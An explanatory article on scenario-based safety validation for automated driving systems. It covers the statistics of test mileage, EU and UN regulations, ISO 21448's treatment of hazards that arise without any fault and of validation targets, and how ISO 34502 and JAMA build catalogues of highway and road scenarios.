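# Scenario-based safety validation standards for automated driving

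## Why automated driving is tested by scenario, and which documents require it

Scenario-based safety validation is a way of showing that a self-driving vehicle is safe enough to put on the road. The manufacturer lists the situations the vehicle could meet, tests how it handles them, and builds a safety argument from the results. The European Union and the United Nations' vehicle forum have based rules on the method, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes standards for carrying it out.

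The system being tested is an automated driving system (ADS), meaning hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task for a sustained time within stated conditions. Robotaxis use an ADS, as do cars that take over on the motorway and let the person behind the wheel stop watching the road. A system that steers and brakes while a human watches the road is not an ADS, because the human is still doing part of the driving.

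The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the EU's rules for fully automated vehicles, defines the driving task as everything a driver does in real time: steering, accelerating and braking, watching the surroundings and recognising what is there, responding to it, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to others with lights or horn. The definition excludes choosing the destination and waypoints. The regulation also separates operational functions, such as braking for an emerging hazard, from tactical ones, such as deciding whether to overtake. The 2022 text distinguished them by timescale, with milliseconds for operational functions and seconds for tactical ones. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) replaced these timescales with descriptions of what each function does.

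Manufacturers design every ADS on the market to work only in certain conditions, which include roads, speeds, weather, time of day and traffic. These conditions are the system's operational design domain (ODD). A claim that an ADS is safe means little until the manufacturer has stated the ODD, because parking cars in a garage and crossing a city at night pose very different problems.

A scenario is a sequence of situations that a tester uses to check whether the automated driving system (ADS) meets its safety requirements. The standard example is the cut-in, in which another vehicle moves from the next lane into the space ahead. The European Commission distinguishes nominal scenarios (ordinary, non-critical traffic), critical scenarios (an improbable event, or low sun glaring into a camera) and failure scenarios (a component breaks).

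### How many miles would be enough

The manufacturer must show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. The European Commission considers the risk unreasonable if occupants and other road users face more danger than they would from a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. This definition suggests measuring the risk directly, by driving the vehicle long enough to compare its rate of deaths with the rate for human drivers.

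In 2016 two researchers at RAND, an American research institute, worked out how long "long enough" is. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, began with the easiest case for the manufacturer, a test fleet that never has a fatal crash. Let *F* be the chance of a failure in any one mile, and *R* = 1 − *F* the chance of getting through that mile without one. The chance of *n* clean miles in a row is then *R* multiplied by itself *n* times. After *n* clean miles, the confidence *C* that the true failure rate is no worse than *F* is

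*C* = 1 − *R*ⁿ, which rearranges to *n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*).

When the event rate *F* is small, ln(*R*) is almost exactly −*F*. At 95% confidence, ln(1 − *C*) is ln(0.05), or about −3, so the distance is roughly 3 / *F*.

In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. Three divided by that rate is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving nonstop at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet, then 55 cars, drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015, less than 0.5 percent of the 275 million.

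Driving those 275 million miles without a death would show only that the fleet is probably no more deadly than human drivers, because a fleet exactly as deadly would still have a 5% chance of doing so. If one death occurred during the test, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles under Kalra and Paddock's general formula for tests with failures. Estimating the fatality rate to within 20%, rather than just bounding it, would take about 8.8 billion miles, because that precision requires data from about 96 deaths. The same hundred cars would need 400 years to drive that far.

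The required mileage depends partly on the choice of benchmark and confidence level. The figure of 1.09 includes motorcyclists, who die at around twenty times the overall rate per mile. Leaving them out lowers the human benchmark and so lengthens the test. Accepting 50% confidence, as the car industry sometimes does for components, shortens it to about 64 million miles, still far more than a test fleet of that period could cover. Tests based on more frequent events are much shorter. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so the original rule requires only about 3.9 million miles without an injury, or 1.6 million without a crash. Test mileage can therefore provide useful evidence about ordinary collisions. A low rate of ordinary collisions does not establish a low rate of fatal ones, however, since a system could reliably avoid minor collisions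 and still fail to detect a stationary lorry at speed.

A larger fleet would finish the test driving sooner. On the same assumptions, 5,000 cars would take three months. But putting 5,000 driverless cars on public roads is already deployment, so the evidence would arrive after the decision it was supposed to inform. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone cannot establish the safety of these vehicles before release, at least for deaths and injuries.

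Even with a bigger fleet, the calculation assumes that *F* stays the same from the first mile to the last. But *F* applies only to one version of the software in one mix of conditions, and developers change the software all the time, often because a test has exposed a weakness. The changed car is probably better, but nobody has measured its failure rate. The old miles may still count as evidence if the developer can explain why the change did not affect the rest of the car's behaviour, but that is an argument about the design, not a statistical result. The European Commission recognises this difficulty in approval law by providing for an identification number for the software relevant to an approval, so that an authority can tell which version it approved.

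The argument is harder to make for end-to-end systems, in which one AI model handles everything from perception to decision. Retraining a network can change its behaviour in situations with no obvious connection to the reason for retraining. Japan raised these systems with the UN's expert group in October 2026. According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs (2026), an online index of regulatory documents, Japan's paper lists limited visibility into the model's decisions, difficulty reproducing its behaviour, and difficulty finding the root cause of an accident.

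### The alternative to counting miles

Most test miles are uneventful and reveal little, so the scenario method concentrates on the moments when something happens. The manufacturer first lists the situations that matter within the ODD, such as a cut-in, a child stepping out from behind a parked van, or a traffic jam just beyond a crest. Engineers then run hard versions of each in a simulator, on a test track and to some extent on public roads, varying speeds and distances. If a dangerous cut-in occurs once in 100,000 miles, a simulator that runs 10,000 of them overnight covers as many as a fleet would meet in a billion miles. The manufacturer then weights the test results by how often each situation occurs in real traffic, because a failure in a situation that arises every day adds more to the overall risk than the same failure in one that arises once in a decade. No list is complete and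 nobody can test every speed and distance, so the manufacturer must also give reasons to think that the list covers the ODD well enough, that cases between two tested cases would have similar results, and that the simulator resembles the road.

Scenario-based testing replaces one impossible measurement with several judgements that critics can challenge. They can ask who chose the scenarios, where the frequencies came from, whether those frequencies hold in another country, and whether the simulated radar behaves like a real one in rain. Even a billion simulated miles' worth of cut-ins would not be good evidence of safety if simulated drivers cut in less aggressively than real ones. Kalra and Paddock also expected some uncertainty to remain despite new methods, and wanted regulations that could change as the evidence came in.

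In the preamble to its 2022 regulation, the European Commission wrote that the assessment "relies heavily on the traffic scenarios" relevant to each use of the vehicle. Citing the complexity of automated driving systems, it also required manufacturers to supplement the performance tests with documentation covering the relevant scenarios and the whole life of the system.

### Standards, regulations and who writes them

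Both standards and regulations call for scenario-based testing. A standard is a written agreement among experts on good practice, and companies can choose whether to follow it. A regulation is law, and a manufacturer that does not comply cannot lawfully sell the vehicle. The difference is smaller in practice because customers write standards into contracts and authorities may accept compliance with them as evidence of sound engineering. Still, an authority cannot refuse approval merely because a company followed one standard instead of another, unless a law makes the other compulsory.

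A document's name does not reliably show whether it is legally binding. The American Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards are binding regulations, and so is China's "national standard" for automated driving, GB 44721:2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Chinese standard came out on 30 July 2026 and applies to new vehicle types from July 2027. A UN Global Technical Regulation, however, does not bind manufacturers until a country has written it into its own law.

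The EU uses type approval, in which an authority must examine and approve a vehicle design before anyone may sell it. In the United States, manufacturers self-certify, declaring that their vehicles comply, and the government steps in afterwards if it finds otherwise. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Sidley, also contrasts how the rules are written. US federal law requires a vehicle safety standard to be specific and objective, while the new UN texts leave the manufacturer to argue that the remaining risk is reasonable. Such an argument fits awkwardly with self-certification. A manufacturer can measure a stopping distance and declare that it passes, but it can't measure whether an argument succeeds, and presumably someone else has to judge that.

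Committees of experts write ISO's standards. Subcommittee 32 of the technical committee on road vehicles is responsible for ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise even when nothing has broken. The standard excludes faults already covered by an older series, ISO 26262, and ISO now lists it as due for revision (ISO, 2022). Subcommittee 33 is responsible for ISO 34502, which covers scenario-based evaluation only on limited-access highways (ISO, 2022), so it does not apply to city streets, where most robotaxis operate.

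The UN rules come from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, known as WP.29. It belongs to the UN Economic Commission for Europe, but any UN member can take part, and China, Japan and the United States do. A working party called GRVA prepares its texts on automated vehicles. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026) describes the two treaties under which the forum develops harmonised vehicle requirements. Under the 1958 Agreement, a qualified majority can adopt a UN Regulation, and the countries that apply it recognise one another's approvals, so manufacturers don't have to repeat the approval process in each market. Under the 1998 Agreement, countries establish Global Technical Regulations by consensus. Each country then takes the text through its own rulemaking, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the American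 road safety agency. A country that finds it cannot adopt the text must notify the forum in writing and give the reason, the notice explains.

The two treaties do not exactly match the two systems of certification. Australia belongs to the 1958 Agreement but issues no type approvals, which its delegate raised when GRVA finished the drafts, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Still, the split explains why the forum produced two texts on automated driving in 2026.

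| Document | Date | Kind | Scope | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | 2011; second edition 2018 | Voluntary standard | Hazards from faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems | Published |
| ISO 21448 | June 2022 | Voluntary standard | Hazards without a fault, from driver assistance to full automation | Published; due for revision |
| ISO 34502 | November 2022 | Voluntary standard | Scenario-based evaluation of ADS on limited-access highways | Published |
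| ISO 34501, 34503, 34504 | 2022 to 2024 | Voluntary standards | Vocabulary, description of the ODD, categories of scenario | Published |
| UN Regulation 157 | Adopted June 2020 | Binding in countries that apply it | Automated lane keeping, with a driver available to take over | In force since January 2021; amendments continue |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | August 2022 | Binding throughout the EU | Fully automated vehicles in predefined areas, on fixed routes between hubs, and in valet parking | In force; amended March 2026 |
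| UN Global Technical Regulation 26 | June 2026 | Model for national law | ADS in passenger and goods vehicles | Established; national adoption to follow |
| UN Regulation 185 | Committee vote June 2026 | Binding, once in force, in countries that apply it | ADS in cars, buses, trucks and small four-wheeled vehicles | Not yet in force |

The last two rows are the most recent, and WP.29 voted on both on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The committee of the 1958 Agreement adopted the new Regulation, and the committee of the 1998 Agreement established the Global Technical Regulation (GlobalAutoRegs, *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*, 2026). Both rely mainly on audited safety management, a safety case and monitoring in service, and neither covers driver assistance.

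Regulation 185 can take effect no earlier than the end of January 2027. The United Nations (2026) issued the formal notice on 30 July and gave governments six months to object. The text, which the notice still calls a draft, fails if more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported at the time that the rules would enter into force in about a month, which was wrong for Regulation 185.

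Until then, a manufacturer seeking approval for an ADS in Europe works under the two older rules. The European Commission's Regulation 2022/1426 covers vehicles that need no driver, and UN Regulation 157 covers those that still need a driver ready to take over. The EU has approved driverless vehicles through a small-series scheme that allows at most 1,500 registrations of a vehicle type each year. In March 2026 the Commission began to lift that cap, starting with valet parking.

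## ISO 21448: hazards that arise without any fault

ISO 21448 is voluntary, but manufacturers in Europe will find it hard to avoid. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) point out in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* that UN Regulation 157 requires auditors to be competent in the standard. A German ordinance on autonomous vehicles also treats compliance as sufficient for a state-of-the-art safety assessment.

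Suppose that a car is driving itself along a motorway with a camera as its main sensor. A lorry has stopped across the lane ahead. Its trailer is pale, the sky behind it is bright, and in the camera image the two are almost the same shade. The software finds no object, and the car does not brake. (The example is invented, and so are its numbers.)

### Faults and functional insufficiencies

If the car had missed the trailer because a corroded connector blanked the image, or because a programming error erased the list of detected objects, the cause would be a fault. ISO 26262 covers such hardware failures and systematic errors, which make a system depart from its intended behaviour. It assumes that the intended behaviour is safe.

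In the lorry example, the camera delivers the image its data sheet specifies and the code runs as written, so neither is faulty. ISO (2022) calls the underlying shortcoming a functional insufficiency. The standard aims for safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which is the absence of unreasonable risk from such insufficiencies.

A functional insufficiency can be in performance or in specification. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as a sensor's range or the available computing power. A specification insufficiency is a wrong or missing requirement, for instance when the requirements leave out an unusual road sign. Either could explain the missed trailer. If the detector was required to detect every stationary vehicle, its performance is insufficient. If the requirements covered only vehicles seen from behind, the detector may meet them fully, and a better camera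 would not necessarily help.

The boundary between ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 is partly a convention. ISO concedes that one could regard functional insufficiencies as systematic faults, but keeps them separate because they need different countermeasures. Putze and colleagues see a further difficulty in ISO's definition of the intended functionality as the specified functionality, because what society demands, what the engineers meant and what they wrote down can all differ.

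### From a bright sky to an injury

A functional insufficiency does no harm by itself. Several other things have to happen first:

1. **Functional insufficiency:** The detector is poor at separating surfaces of similar brightness. Every car of this model has the weakness on every trip.
2. **Triggering condition:** A pale trailer stands against a bright sky. A triggering condition is a specific feature of a scenario that sets off the system's unsuitable reaction.
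3. **Hazardous behaviour:** The car drives on as if the trailer were not there.
4. **Exposure:** The trailer is in the car's own path, so that driving on would put people in danger.
5. **Failure to control:** Nobody brakes or steers away in time, and no other system does so either.
6. **Harm:** The collision injures someone.

The chain can break at any step. For example, a radar might detect a trailer that the camera misses, preventing the camera's error from leading to hazardous vehicle behaviour. ISO calls the camera's error an output insufficiency. It calls the weakness behind the error a multiple-point functional insufficiency if the vehicle behaves dangerously only when another component also falls short, such as when the radar software filters out the trailer as an overhead sign.

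Putze and colleagues found that ISO 21448 never defines "hazardous behaviour", although its definitions of hazard, triggering condition and functional insufficiency all depend on the term. They propose starting from harm and defining the other terms in relation to it. A test team needs to know what qualifies as hazardous behaviour before it can count instances of it. In the lorry example, the car behaves hazardously whenever it ignores a pale trailer, including one in the next lane that it passes safely.

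### Misuse, abuse and other exclusions

ISO 21448 also covers misuse that a manufacturer could reasonably foresee. Some misuse directly triggers the hazardous behaviour, as when a driver switches on a motorway function in a city and the car fails to react to a stop sign. Other misuse makes the outcome worse or harder to prevent, as when a driver who is supposed to supervise the car falls asleep or a passenger unbuckles a seat belt.

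The standard does not cover deliberate abuse. The draft that preceded it, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), gives the example of a substitute hand that fools the sensor checking for hands on the steering wheel. ISO also excludes cybersecurity threats, hazards from the technology itself (such as eye damage from a lidar beam), and functions such as airbags for which engineers already have trusted methods. The draft also left out compliance with traffic law, except where breaking a rule could create a safety hazard. ISO limits harm to injury and damage to health, so property damage does not count.

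Excluding abuse makes the statistics much easier. Engineers can use traffic data to estimate how often a pale trailer happens to stand against a bright sky, but not how often someone would park one there on purpose, because a person who has found the weakness can exploit it every day.

### The four areas

ISO sorts scenarios into four areas by whether the developer knows about them and whether they are hazardous for the system in question. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), the predecessor of the current standard, sets an aim for three of these areas.

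| Area | Scenarios | Example | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known, not hazardous | A dark lorry against a bright sky | Keep or enlarge |
| 2 | Known, hazardous | A pale lorry against a bright sky, once engineers have seen the camera miss one | Shrink by improving or restricting the function |
| 3 | Unknown, hazardous | A polished tanker that mirrors the empty road, before anyone has thought of it | Shrink as far as acceptable effort allows |
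| 4 | Unknown, not hazardous | An odd load that the car would handle correctly | None |

Discovering a scenario moves it from area 3 to area 2, and a design change can then move it to area 1. The number of scenarios in an area matters less than how often vehicles will meet them, so the 2022 edition states its goals as reductions in probability in the passages quoted in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024).

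### From specification to operation

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) summarises the nine clauses of ISO 21448 that set out the work. The work starts in Clause 5 with a specification of what the function does, how the system is built and what its limits are. For the motorway car, the specification should record that the camera loses contrast in glare. The developer updates the specification whenever later work reveals another weakness.

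Under Clause 6, the team evaluates the consequences of hazardous behaviour before investigating its causes. For example, it considers what could happen if the car failed to slow for an obstacle. The team can set a behaviour aside only if every resulting hazard is either harmless or generally controllable. Missing a trailer at motorway speed is neither. ISO 26262 grades severity, controllability and exposure, whereas Clause 6 reduces the first two to yes-or-no questions and omits exposure. Putze and colleagues consider this a possible step backwards and criticise ISO for giving no reason for it. However, omitting exposure prevents a team from dismissing a hazard at this stage merely because it is rare. The team also decides at this stage how much risk it will tolerate.

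Clause 7 then covers the search for causes. Engineers can start from a known weakness and look for scenarios that would expose it, or start from road conditions and ask which components they would disturb. ISO's 2019 text lists a rising sun as a problem for cameras, rain and snow for radar, and a heavy woollen coat for ultrasonic sensors. An engineer who knows that the detector relies on contrast would look for other objects on a motorway that can be the same colour as the sky.

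The team then judges whether the design is acceptable as it stands. The remaining risk must be below the tolerated level, and no known scenario may pose an unreasonable risk to specific road users. The second condition is needed because the average risk can be low even when the risk in one place is high. For example, a car that misses every pale lorry at one hilltop junction on sunny mornings endangers the people who use that junction, even if the national accident rate is low.

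Clause 8 covers design changes. The developer could retrain the detector, add a different type of sensor, or lower the car's speed when the sun is low. The developer could also prevent the system from operating in glare, but the car then needs to recognise glare reliably, and its method for doing so may have weaknesses of its own. After a change, the process returns to the specification.

Clause 9 calls for a test strategy, with reasons why the chosen methods and targets would show that the risk is acceptable. Under Clause 10, engineers test the known scenarios, checking sensing, planning and actuation separately and then the complete vehicle. For example, they might replay recorded images with the sun at different angles, then place a pale dummy trailer on a test track on a bright evening. Clause 11 covers unknown scenarios, and its recommended methods include exploring real traffic and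 running a fleet over long periods.

Clause 12 covers the release decision. The 2019 text offered a choice of acceptance, conditional acceptance or rejection, and its example of an automatic emergency brake shows how much the decision depends on judgement. In that example, the developers eliminate every known cause of unwanted braking except a drinks can moving in front of the radar, which they accept because they assume it is very rare. Clause 13, which ISO added in 2022, requires monitoring after release, including checks on whether the estimate of remaining risk was accurate.

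Putze and colleagues found that Clauses 6, 7 and 9 of ISO 21448 allow a company to evaluate every risk purely qualitatively, and that the standard's binding requirements are few and abstract. Two companies could therefore both claim compliance while having very different amounts of evidence.

### Deriving a validation target

A company that wants a numerical argument needs an acceptance criterion and a validation target. The acceptance criterion is the level of risk it will tolerate, such as one accident per a given number of kilometres. The validation target is the amount of evidence that would show the system meets the criterion, such as an endurance run of a set length without hazardous behaviour.

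ISO lets a company justify the criterion by arguing that the new system is at least as good as existing ones, that it prevents more harm than it causes, that reducing the risk further would not be reasonably practicable, or that the system adds little to the lowest natural death rate in the population. These arguments can lead to different numbers, and ISO does not choose between them.

An annex to the standard shows how to get from the criterion to the target. Let *A* be the tolerated rate of harm and *R* the rate of hazardous behaviour. Then

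*A* = *R* × *P*(exposure) × *P*(no control) × *P*(injury),

where each probability assumes that the previous steps in the chain have occurred. Suppose that the company tolerates one injury from missed trailers in 10 million hours, so that *A* is 10⁻⁷ per hour. Suppose also that one ignored trailer in ten is in the car's path, that one in ten of those encounters ends in a collision, and that one collision in ten injures someone. Then

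*R* = 10⁻⁷ / (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) = 10⁻⁴ per hour.

The car may therefore ignore a trailer at most once in 10,000 hours. By the zero-event formula that Kalra and Paddock used for test mileage, about 30,000 hours without an ignored trailer would show with 95% confidence that the car meets this limit. A hundred cars driving continuously could complete those hours in less than two weeks. Validating a target based directly on injuries would take 30 million hours.

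Betschinske and colleagues note that ISO sets no minimum confidence level. At 63% confidence, a level the 2019 text uses as an illustration, 10,000 hours would be enough, while 99% would take about 46,000. The team also has to set the rules before testing starts. If the car ignores a trailer in hour 29,000, the test has failed. Adding hours until the result looks acceptable would give an unsafe system extra chances to pass by luck.

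### How far the assumptions hold

The formula assumes that events occur independently and at a constant rate, but ignored trailers probably would not. Ten cars with the same software may pass the same stopped lorry on one bright evening and all miss it. If misses always came in groups of ten, a system exactly at the limit would produce one group per 100,000 hours on average. It would then have a 74% chance of completing 30,000 hours without a miss, instead of the 5% the test is supposed to allow. Adding cars to the fleet does not solve this problem if they all drive the same roads in the same weather.

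The test hours must also resemble the hours the car will drive in service. Suppose the car ignores trailers only when the sun is low, and low sun makes up 5% of driving where the company sells the car but 0.5% where it tested. The true rate in service could then be ten times the limit the test appeared to establish. An example in the 2019 text prescribes shares of driving by time of day, speed and weather, such as 15% at dusk. Matching each share separately does not ensure that the fleet meets enough pale trailers in low sun, because that depends on how often the two occur together.

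The target depends heavily on the three probabilities of 0.1, and small errors in them multiply. If each were really 0.2, the tolerated rate would fall to an eighth and the target would rise to about 240,000 hours. The assumption about control is especially doubtful for an ADS. In a car with driver assistance, the driver may see the lorry and brake. When nobody is watching the road, the probability that control fails could be close to one, which would raise the target from 30,000 to 300,000 hours unless an independent emergency brake compensated.

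Putze and colleagues identify further problems in ISO's example. The standard treats the probabilities as known from field data, but they can depend on the system under test. A car that mostly uses motorways will meet more lorries than one that avoids motorways, so figures from an earlier model may not apply to a new one. The example also considers only one hazardous behaviour, but several can cause the same harm, and their contributions must be added. If ten behaviours shared the tolerated rate of 10⁻⁷ equally, each would need its own target of 300,000 hours. They propose instead adding up the risk over every known combination of triggering condition, hazardous behaviour and hazardous event, and requiring evidence for each probability or a reason why none is needed.

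If a car fails to detect a trailer in the next lane, it drives on normally, and its own records may show an empty road. A run with no recorded events is therefore weak evidence of safety unless a second sensor, a human observer or a later review of the recordings could have revealed such misses.

### What nobody has thought of

Betschinske and colleagues describe a shorter method for known triggering conditions, and ISO includes it in an annex. The team estimates separately how often the condition occurs and how often the system fails when it does. If cars meet a pale trailer against a bright sky once in ten hours, a limit of one miss per 10,000 hours allows one miss per 1,000 such trailers. About 3,000 encounters without a miss would show this at 95% confidence. Because both estimates are uncertain, each needs a higher confidence, for example 97.5%, which raises the number to about 3,700.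 Engineers can collect these encounters much faster from recordings and track tests than by waiting for them on the road. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) similarly recommends setting separate targets for each class of scenario.

This route does not work for area 3, because testers cannot stage a scenario they have not thought of. The main objection to ISO 21448 is that it asks a company to show that area 3 is acceptably small even though nobody can measure its size directly.

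Long test drives partly answer the objection. They expose the car to both known and unknown scenarios as often as these occur on the road, and so put an upper bound on the combined failure rate. But a low bound requires a long test. If the probabilities of exposure and of failed control were both close to one, the lorry example would need 3 million event-free hours, or more than three years of continuous driving by a hundred cars. With a shorter test, the company would need another argument to show that the failure rate was low enough.

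One such argument uses the rate at which new kinds of scenario still appear. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, approximates the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind as the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of observations. If 10,000 recorded encounters with lorries include 20 kinds that occurred only once, the estimated chance that the next encounter will be of a new kind is about 0.2%. Betschinske and colleagues cite a related method for calculating the probability that a scenario of a given frequency is still missing from a data set.

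These estimates help engineers decide whether to keep looking, but they are weaker evidence about risk. They depend on how finely engineers divide the scenarios. If "stationary lorry" is a single kind, the pale trailer counts as already seen. New scenarios also differ in how dangerous they are, and more data will not show what happens on roads where the fleet never drives. Betschinske and colleagues found no agreed threshold in the literature for sufficient coverage.

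Another approach extrapolates from near misses to collisions. In work that Betschinske and colleagues review, it required much less driving and gave results consistent with accident statistics, although the estimates varied with how the researchers measured near misses. It seems less suited to the missed trailer, because a car that detects a trailer brakes in good time, and researchers can learn little from its braking about how often it will fail to detect one.

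Monitoring cars in service can supply the driving hours that a test fleet cannot. Ten thousand cars driving an hour a day would complete 3 million hours in ten months. Statistically, this is a strong reply to the objection, but the public bears the risk while the evidence accumulates. Betschinske and colleagues assessed ten ways to reduce pre-release road testing and concluded that none could fully replace it.

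### Learned components, whole systems and the revision

ISO has since published two documents that fill gaps in ISO 21448. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI components in road vehicles. A PAS, or publicly available specification, can be issued before ISO has the agreement needed for a full standard. ISO/PAS 8800 addresses both errors in an AI component and outputs that are not good enough, and it sets out a safety process that covers requirements, data, testing and monitoring in use. The data stage is especially relevant to the missed trailer. A developer would have to specify what the training and test data must contain, which could include pale vehicles seen side-on against bright backgrounds, and check that the data meet the specification. This makes one likely cause of the failure easier to find, but only if someone thinks to include pale trailers in the specification.

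ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification from 2025, covers the automated driving system as a whole. It applies to level 3 systems, which need a person ready to take over, and level 4 systems, which do not. It brings together design, verification and validation, and considers cybersecurity where it affects safety. It does not appear to settle how much road testing is enough. Betschinske and colleagues quote a draft suggesting that level 3 systems need about as much as current level 2 systems, in which the driver still supervises. They observe that the method used to derive the amount for level 2 would produce an infeasible target for higher levels. The draft's suggestion therefore seems to reflect what companies can manage more than the risk calculation.

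ISO has begun the planned revision of ISO 21448. DIN's *Road vehicles*, a project page from the German standards body, gives 14 October 2025 as the start of the work. ISO's catalogue entry for the new edition, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, lists 3 July 2026 as the start of the working-draft stage. The scope still has the 2022 wording, which excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate abuse.

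## ISO 34502: building a catalogue of foreseeable scenarios

Clause 7 of ISO 21448 tells developers to look for scenarios in which a weakness could lead to an accident, but it does not list them. ISO 34502 describes how to build a catalogue of situations that an ADS can be expected to encounter on limited-access highways, with a range of speeds and distances for each. A company that follows ISO 34502 must also apply ISO 21448.

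### Where the method came from

Much of the method comes from Japan. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) funds the SAKURA Project, in which vehicle manufacturers and research institutes record traffic and develop scenarios, according to the project's *Safety Assurance Kudos for Reliable Autonomous vehicles*. An ISO working group started five projects on test scenarios in September 2018, and Japan led the one on the evaluation framework, using SAKURA's results. ISO published ISO 34502 on 2 November 2022, according to METI's *New International Standard Issued for the Scenario-Based Safety Evaluation Framework* (2022). The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association (JAMA) has published its own, longer version of the method since 2020.

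These efforts shared personnel. Taniguchi, who wrote *A linked scenario database and virtual environment to enhance automated driving safety* (2021), was a Toyota manager who led both JAMA's safety assurance committee and SAKURA. The companies that have to pass the tests therefore played a large part in designing them, and one of the method's limits reflects their interests. JAMA's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* (2026) leaves out situations where danger is still building. For example, a careful driver would drop back from a lorry whose load looked likely to fall, but JAMA's tests begin when the load comes off. JAMA treats anticipation as a matter for competition between manufacturers.

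The ISO series includes standards on vocabulary, the ODD and scenario categories, as well as ISO 34505, which covers evaluating scenarios and turning them into test cases.

### Three kinds of disturbance

The combinations of weather, roads and traffic are practically endless, so JAMA starts from the driving task instead. It divides the task into three steps and asks what could disturb each one.

| Step | What the step produces | Disturbance | Examples |
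|---|---|---|---|
| Perceiving | Positions of the vehicle and of everything around it | Perception | Glare, dirt on a sensor, a car hidden behind a lorry |
| Deciding | A path and a target speed | Traffic | A cut-in, hard braking ahead |
| Controlling | Commands to the steering, brakes and motor | Vehicle control | Crosswind, a wet bend, a burst tyre |

The division makes engineers translate everyday conditions into physical effects. Rain, for example, weakens sensor signals and reduces tyre grip, so it belongs in two classes and needs a different measurement in each.

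ISO considers only general physical limits in this analysis, such as a sensor's field of view. It excludes weaknesses of a particular design, such as a learning algorithm's failure to classify an object that the sensor has detected. This lets different manufacturers, or a regulator, reuse the same catalogue. The catalogue could include a pale trailer against a bright sky, because low contrast is a general problem for cameras, but it would miss a trailer that one company's detector overlooks because the training images showed few trailers from the side. ISO leaves such cases to a separate analysis of the system under ISO 21448. JAMA's list of camera problems has an entry for objects missing from the training data, but the entry cannot specify which objects those are.

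ISO put the physics-based method in an informative annex, and another annex describes a different way to derive scenarios. A company can therefore conform to the standard without using the three classes.

### Counting the traffic scenarios

A traffic scenario combines the shape of the road, the manoeuvre of the ADS vehicle and the behaviour of another vehicle. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (Reimann, Bray et al., 2024) reproduces ISO's table for highways. It has three kinds of road section (main roadway, merge zone and departure zone), two manoeuvres (keeping the lane and changing it) and four behaviours (cutting in, cutting out, accelerating and decelerating), which gives 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 scenarios. ISO also considers the other vehicle's position, because an accelerating car can endanger the ADS vehicle only from behind. The cut-out on the main roadway needs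 a third vehicle, because the danger comes from a slow car that the departing one was hiding.

JAMA also covers ordinary roads and arrives at 58 scenarios. This number is not a simple product, because JAMA assumes that vehicles turn only at intersections and do not change lanes there. Its table has eight patterns for each of two manoeuvres on a plain stretch of road, six for each at merges, six for each at branches and nine for each at intersections:

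2 × 8 + 2 × 6 + 2 × 6 + 2 × 9 = 58.

JAMA adds eight more scenarios for pedestrians by distinguishing two kinds of road, two manoeuvres on each, and whether the pedestrian is already in the vehicle's path or about to enter it. Cyclists fall under the same patterns as vehicles, but motorcycles need two extra positions because they can ride beside a car in the same lane.

Both totals count classes of situation, and one class can contain many arrangements. Suppose the car ahead brakes hard and the ADS vehicle needs a space to move into. JAMA considers five neighbouring spaces, each either free or occupied, which gives 2⁵ = 32 arrangements before accounting for how the other vehicles move.

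The descriptions also leave room for interpretation. Reimann and colleagues turned the 24 highway scenarios into logical formulas so that software could find them in driving records. Their early formulas matched some recordings trivially, for instance when the vehicles were already dangerously close at the start, so they added a condition that the scene must begin safely. They also had to define "dangerous", and used an existing formula for the safe distance between two moving vehicles. The finished formulas detected nearly all the traffic disturbances in their dataset, although they also proposed extending ISO's list. Two companies that made these choices differently could count different numbers of cut-ins in the same recording.

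### From sensor physics to a test

For perception, JAMA crosses two lists. The first contains things that can interfere with sensing, such as snow on the sensor cover, noise barriers, tunnels and the shape of a fallen object. The second contains the physical effects through which they interfere, which differ for radar, lidar and cameras. In radar, for instance, an echo can be too weak, arrive from a misleading direction or disappear among unwanted echoes. If several things act through the same effect, engineers need to test only one of them, provided the test is at least as severe as anything in the ODD.

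One of JAMA's examples is a motorcycle riding beside a lorry. The power of a radar echo is

*P* = *P*ₜ*G*²*λ*²*σ* / ((4π)³*r*⁴),

where *P*ₜ is the transmitted power, *G* the antenna's gain in the direction of the target, *λ* the wavelength, *σ* the target's radar cross-section and *r* its distance. Side by side, the two vehicles have the same *r* and almost the same *G*, so their echoes differ mainly because of *σ*. Suppose that the lorry's cross-section is 100 times the motorcycle's. Its echo is then 100 times as strong, and the motorcycle's can vanish beside it. Because power falls with the fourth power of distance, the motorcycle would have to be about three times closer than the lorry to return an equally strong echo. The resulting test pairs a strong reflector with a weak one as the ADS vehicle closes in on both, and varies their types and positions.

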